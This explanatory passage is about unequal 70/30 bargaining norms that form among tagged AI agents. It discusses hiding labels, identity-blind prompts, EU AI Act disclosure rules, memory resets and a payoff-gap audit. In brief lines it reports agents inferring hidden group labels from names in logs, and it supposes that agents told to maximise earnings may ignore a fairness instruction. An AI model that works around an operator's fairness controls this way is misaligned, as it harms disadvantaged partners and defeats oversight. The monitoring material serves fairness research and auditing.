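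The evidence for this remedy comes from bargaining models and simulations, not from experiments with language models. O'Connor similarly argues that in human societies, reforms that leave differences in power intact are unlikely to work, so redistribution of wealth and legal protection of marginalised groups' political influence should accompany appeals to fairness. O'Connor takes the models to suggest that reparations would do more than implicit-bias training. A regulator could also impose quotas, but in the hiring model these sometimes reduced the share of the disadvantaged group that was qualified.

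### Hiding labels

Suppose the tags disappear from a population with a 70/30 norm between two groups of equal size, whose members split equally within their own group. Dark agents remember as many demands for 50 as for 30, so they ask everyone for half, which earns 50 on average, compared with 35 for asking for 70. Light agents remember as many demands for 70 as for 50, so at first they ask everyone for 30. Once they have seen dark agents ask for half, they do the same, which ends the norm.

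The effect of removing the tags depends on which group stops seeing them. If only light agents stopped seeing them, dark agents would still demand 70 from light agents. Light agents would at first ask everyone for 30, including each other, and average 30 instead of 40. If only dark agents stopped seeing the tags, dark agents would average 50 instead of 60. Dark agents therefore have a reason to look for other clues to a partner's group. Chen's agents could identify groups from names in their logs after the labels disappeared.

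An operator can also leave the labels visible and tell agents to ignore them. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents playing fictional characters. Each agent answered an exam question alone, then saw the answers of two others, one playing a similar character and the other a different one. In cases where the agent was first right, the researchers measured how much more often it switched to a wrong answer from the similar character than to one from the different character.

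GPT-4o agents favored answers from characters similar to their own, and hiding the character descriptions removed most of this bias. On a set of hard questions called MMLU-Pro, when both of the other answers were wrong and the characters differed most, the agents adopted the similar character's answer 20.8 percentage points more often than the different character's. When only one character was right, 87% of the agents' final answers were correct if it was the similar one, but only 58% if it was the different one.

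Lei and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt:

- An identity-blind instruction told the agent to judge answers by their accuracy, and not by its similarity to whoever gave them.
- A structured exercise made it list reasons why each answer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, before deciding.
- An imaginary panel added the views of a logician and a sceptic.

All three remedies reduced the bias, and the simplest, the identity-blind instruction, worked best. However, the researchers tested them only with GPT-4o, an older model, and only on MMLU-Pro.

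The result may not carry over to bargaining. Ignoring who gave an answer makes an agent more likely to be right, so the instruction helps with its task. In bargaining, however, a dark agent that ignores tags gives up 20 whenever it meets a light agent that would have accepted 30. An operator who profits from the norm has little reason to add the instruction, and an agent told to maximise its earnings may not follow it consistently.

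O'Connor thinks removing social categories altogether is usually impractical, and notes that reforms against inequity often need to recognise them. Making categories more ambiguous or easier to change is more realistic. Sumptuary laws once did the opposite by stopping oppressed racial groups from adopting the dress of privileged ones. Hiding tags among AI agents could also cause problems where partners have to do different jobs, because they may need the tags to coordinate.

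The label "human" needs particular care because hiding it could remove a protection against favouritism as well as the basis for an unequal norm. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents favoured their own group less when they believed the other group was human, but this effect weakened when the researchers undermined that belief.

### Rules that require disclosure

European Union law limits how far operators can hide the label "AI". The EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Amendments made in 2026 left this duty unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current text, as consolidated in July 2026.

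According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A grace period until 2 December covered only the requirement that systems already on the market mark AI-generated content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to agents that negotiate or make contracts with people. Such an agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The guidelines are not binding, and they exclude exchanges between AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. Article 50 therefore leaves operators free to hide model names and other tags when agents bargain only with each other.

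When a person is involved, the conflict is only partial. The person has to know that the other party is an AI, but this duty doesn't require anyone to tell the AI that its partner is human. A marketplace could show a notice on the person's screen and keep both labels out of the agent's prompt. However, the guidelines advise agents to identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to meet a person. If agents can read each other's notices, they can infer that a partner without one is probably human, so the marketplace would have to remove the notices from exchanges between agents.

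The guidelines also suggest that agents identify themselves with verifiable credentials, which would give them the kind of hard-to-fake label that an unequal norm depends on.

Disclosure may also hurt the people whom agents represent, since people in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment gave worse terms to players labelled AI, even when they read that the AI acted for someone. But without disclosure, people could not tell when they were negotiating with an AI or decide how far to trust it. It seems better to keep disclosure and use something else, such as a guaranteed fallback, to protect the terms that represented people get.

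### Changing histories, memories and meetings

Chen's language-model agents split points almost evenly after reading logs in which everyone had done so, but Chen tested only one decision after each written log. Based on the bargaining model, the effect could fade if only some agents received such a log.

Suppose a new agent joins a population with a 70/30 norm and starts with a log of 20 equal splits. A light agent would ask for half and fail until it had met nine dark agents that demand 70, forgoing about 270 in total payoff. A dark agent would keep asking for half until it had met fifteen light agents that accept 30. Fair histories are therefore more useful when given to the dominant side, and giving them only to the disadvantaged side can hurt it. If the logs are invented, the agents also lose accurate information about their partners.

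A public reprimand was the most effective repair in Chen's experiments, but it doesn't solve this problem because it restored loyalty within a group rather than fairness towards outsiders.

Shorter memories make resistance cheaper, but they also make equal division less secure.

| Demands an agent remembers | Medium demands before a dark agent stops demanding 70 | Loss per light agent if all resist | High demands before a light agent gives up equal division |
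|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 60 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 180 | 9 |
| 200 | 58 | 1,740 | 81 |

Poza and colleagues found unequal norms under the original decision rule only in small populations with short memories. Shortening memories for a limited time, while light agents resist, might help dissolve an unequal norm without leaving equal division vulnerable afterwards. The dominant side's memories should be shortened too, because in Young's model the group with shorter memories gets the worse deal in the long run.

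Erasing every agent's memory at once lets a population start over. Replacing or resetting agents a few at a time probably would not, because each new agent learns the norm from those that still follow it, as in Gelpí and colleagues' experiment. Even a full reset would not remove preferences that come from training, and it would erase what agents had learned about which partners are reliable.

More random behaviour could also help a population leave a norm, but inefficiently. If light agents choose among the three demands at random in some meetings and ask for 30 in the rest, demanding 70 remains a dark agent's best reply on average until light agents choose at random in two-thirds of meetings. Many of those random choices waste the resource or repeat the old demand. If light agents always ask for half when they experiment, they need to experiment in only 29% of meetings.

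Randomness seems to weaken conformity among language models more reliably than it weakens favouritism. Okawa had agents assign sets of tasks, such as coordinating security or arranging food, to a man's or a woman's name, and adjusted how strongly each agent preferred one answer. In every model family tested, the group came close to agreement when that preference was strong enough and randomness was low. By contrast, Lei and colleagues found that agents favoured similar characters at every level of randomness they tried.

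The evidence that changing who meets whom can dissolve an unequal norm comes mostly from simulations. Giving agents a few fixed neighbours could let resistance begin locally and spread, but it could also help unequal norms persist locally. Letting agents choose their partners freely allows light agents to avoid bad deals, but it also separates the groups.

### Monitoring whole populations

An operator has to notice an unequal norm before trying to end it, and ordinary performance figures may not reveal one. Under a settled 70/30 norm, every deal succeeds and nothing is wasted, just as under equal division. Lee's simulation showed that overall counts of actions can also hide the inequality, because they don't record who received each action.

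Testing agents one at a time is also not enough. A light agent that asks for 30 may just look cautious, and a dark agent may ask for half when a tester shows it no tag. Flint and colleagues found that a population can settle on the option that its members disliked when tested alone.

Caticha and colleagues argue that an isolated test may detect a bias but can't show how interaction will organise the population. They propose measuring how trust, agreement and group labels are related across pairs of agents throughout the population. These measures can identify groups that distrust each other, but not which group is worse off, because distrust can be equally strong on both sides.

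A measurement based on payoffs would address the question directly. For every meeting between the groups, an auditor records what each side received, and calculates

*G* = (average payoff of dark agents when they meet light ones) − (average payoff of light agents when they meet dark ones)

*G* is zero under equal division and 40 under a 70/30 norm. The calculation has to include failed deals, counted at whatever each side received when bargaining broke down. The auditor should also compare how often each group gets the chance to make a deal, since a group can lose by being excluded as well as by getting bad terms.

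Averaging *G* over separate runs or regions can hide a norm. If dark agents lead by 40 in five runs and light agents lead by 40 in five others, the average is zero although every run is unequal. The auditor should average the absolute values of *G* instead. To test whether a gap is due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the tags among the agents many times and recalculate *G* each time. A gap larger than nearly all the shuffled ones is unlikely to be due to chance.

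A difference in ability could still explain the gap. To rule this out, the auditor can add identical new agents and assign their tags at random. If the norm gives dark tags 70 and light tags 30, the groups are the same size, and members of the same group split evenly, then new agents with dark tags will average about 60 across all their meetings once they have learned the norm, and those with light tags about 40.

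Monitoring could also detect an unequal norm while it is forming. A light agent used to equal division lowers its demand once more than 40% of the dark agents it remembers have demanded High. If that share rises from 5% to 20% across the population, the operator still has time to act before most light agents lower their demands.

The auditor needs to know the tags even when the agents can't see them. This is easy when the tags are model names, but harder when they describe the people the agents represent. In 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act to allow, but not require, companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. Companies may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment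 gives particular weight to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as happens when agents learn from their own past deals.

One successful intervention may not be enough. O'Connor compares inequity to a hydra whose heads grow back, because it can emerge under minimal conditions. Fairness therefore requires continual effort. The basic bargaining model gives more reason for optimism, since equal division is harder to overturn than a 70/30 norm once a population has reached it. But that stability applies only to the labels and deals the agents already know. Each new model name, credential or type of contract can allow an unequal norm to emerge again, so operators would need to repeat the measurement whenever they introduce one.
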